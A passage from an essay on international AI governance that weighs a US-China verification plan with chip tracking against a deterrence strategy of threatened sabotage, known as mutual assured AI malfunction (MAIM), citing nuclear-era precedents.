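Plan A also has no fixed way to settle disputes. In its scenario for 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way to let models keep learning after their release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators do not. The American president telephones Xi, they bargain and threaten, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The critic thinks neither government would put its economy at the other's mercy without knowing how such disputes would be settled. He suspects the plan omits a voting rule because any rule that suited one country would be unacceptable to the other. The Soviet Union objected to majority voting in 1946 for the same reason. The Plan A author answers that even case-by-case bargaining,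 with everyone's research visible, would be better than the present situation. That may be true, and it is a reason to try the plan, but it does not show that governments would sign it, which is what the critic doubts.

The authors expect some cheating. According to the contributor, they estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a country secretly training AI on the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The remaining 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 chips, based on Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier chips. The 98.5 per cent estimate is far higher than the share Epoch could find from public sources, though governments would have the manufacturers' sales records.

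A reader points out in the comments on *AI 2040 Plan A* that publishing research cannot be undone. If the deal collapsed, China and any secret project would keep everything they had learned. Both countries might also have many more chips by then, which they could quickly use for the research they had banned. The contributor takes collapse seriously, noting that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and wants Plan A to achieve its aims within a decade or two. The United States would make most of the irreversible disclosures under Plan A, whereas in 1946 the Soviets would have made them.

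### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Wang, now of Meta, proposed a third approach, based on threats, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, each country would be deterred from trying to build a superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an escalation ladder that runs from cyberattacks and corrupted models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories.

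MAIM does not require a treaty, a Senate vote or a generous leader, which suits a government that rejects global rules. It also avoids the question of the veto, since any country able to attack can punish a violation. Preventive war against the Soviet Union would have worked in a similar way, except that only one side had the bomb in 1946, while under MAIM both sides are supposed to be vulnerable.

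*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sees some merit in mutual deterrence, because it would slow both countries down, whereas a race speeds them up. But an attack could lead to a wider war. If companies protected their projects well enough against hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and that would be dangerously unstable.

The precedents for sabotage are mixed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, Allied sabotage of the German one during the Second World War, and American cyber sabotage in North Korea. North Korea built bombs anyway. In all three cases the attacker was much stronger than its target or already at war with it, so they are weak evidence about sabotage between two nuclear powers at peace.

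Each country must also know when to act. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts may disagree about whether a training run will produce a superintelligence. A government that attacks too early may start a conflict over an ordinary commercial model, but if it waits for certainty, it may be too late. The critic of Plan A makes this point about the plan's own threat, under which either country could destroy the other's computing but would lose its own. He adds that a country less dependent on chips might carry out the threat just to gain an advantage.

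Hatz describes a second, nearly opposite use of deterrence. Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that countries could threaten to retaliate against attacks on their essential AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers might coexist fairly peacefully. If China adopted that policy while the United States adopted MAIM, each might regard its own threat as defensive, and a single act of sabotage could trigger both threats.

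Deterrence also faces the problem of disclosure. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* finds that it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) therefore want governments to make their data centres more transparent and build them far from cities. These measures include much of what an inspection agreement would require, but their explicit purpose is to show a rival what to attack. Carrying out the threat could also destroy the monitoring on which a later agreement would depend. After Iran's nuclear plants were bombed, the IAEA withdrew its inspectors and then lost track of the enriched uranium.
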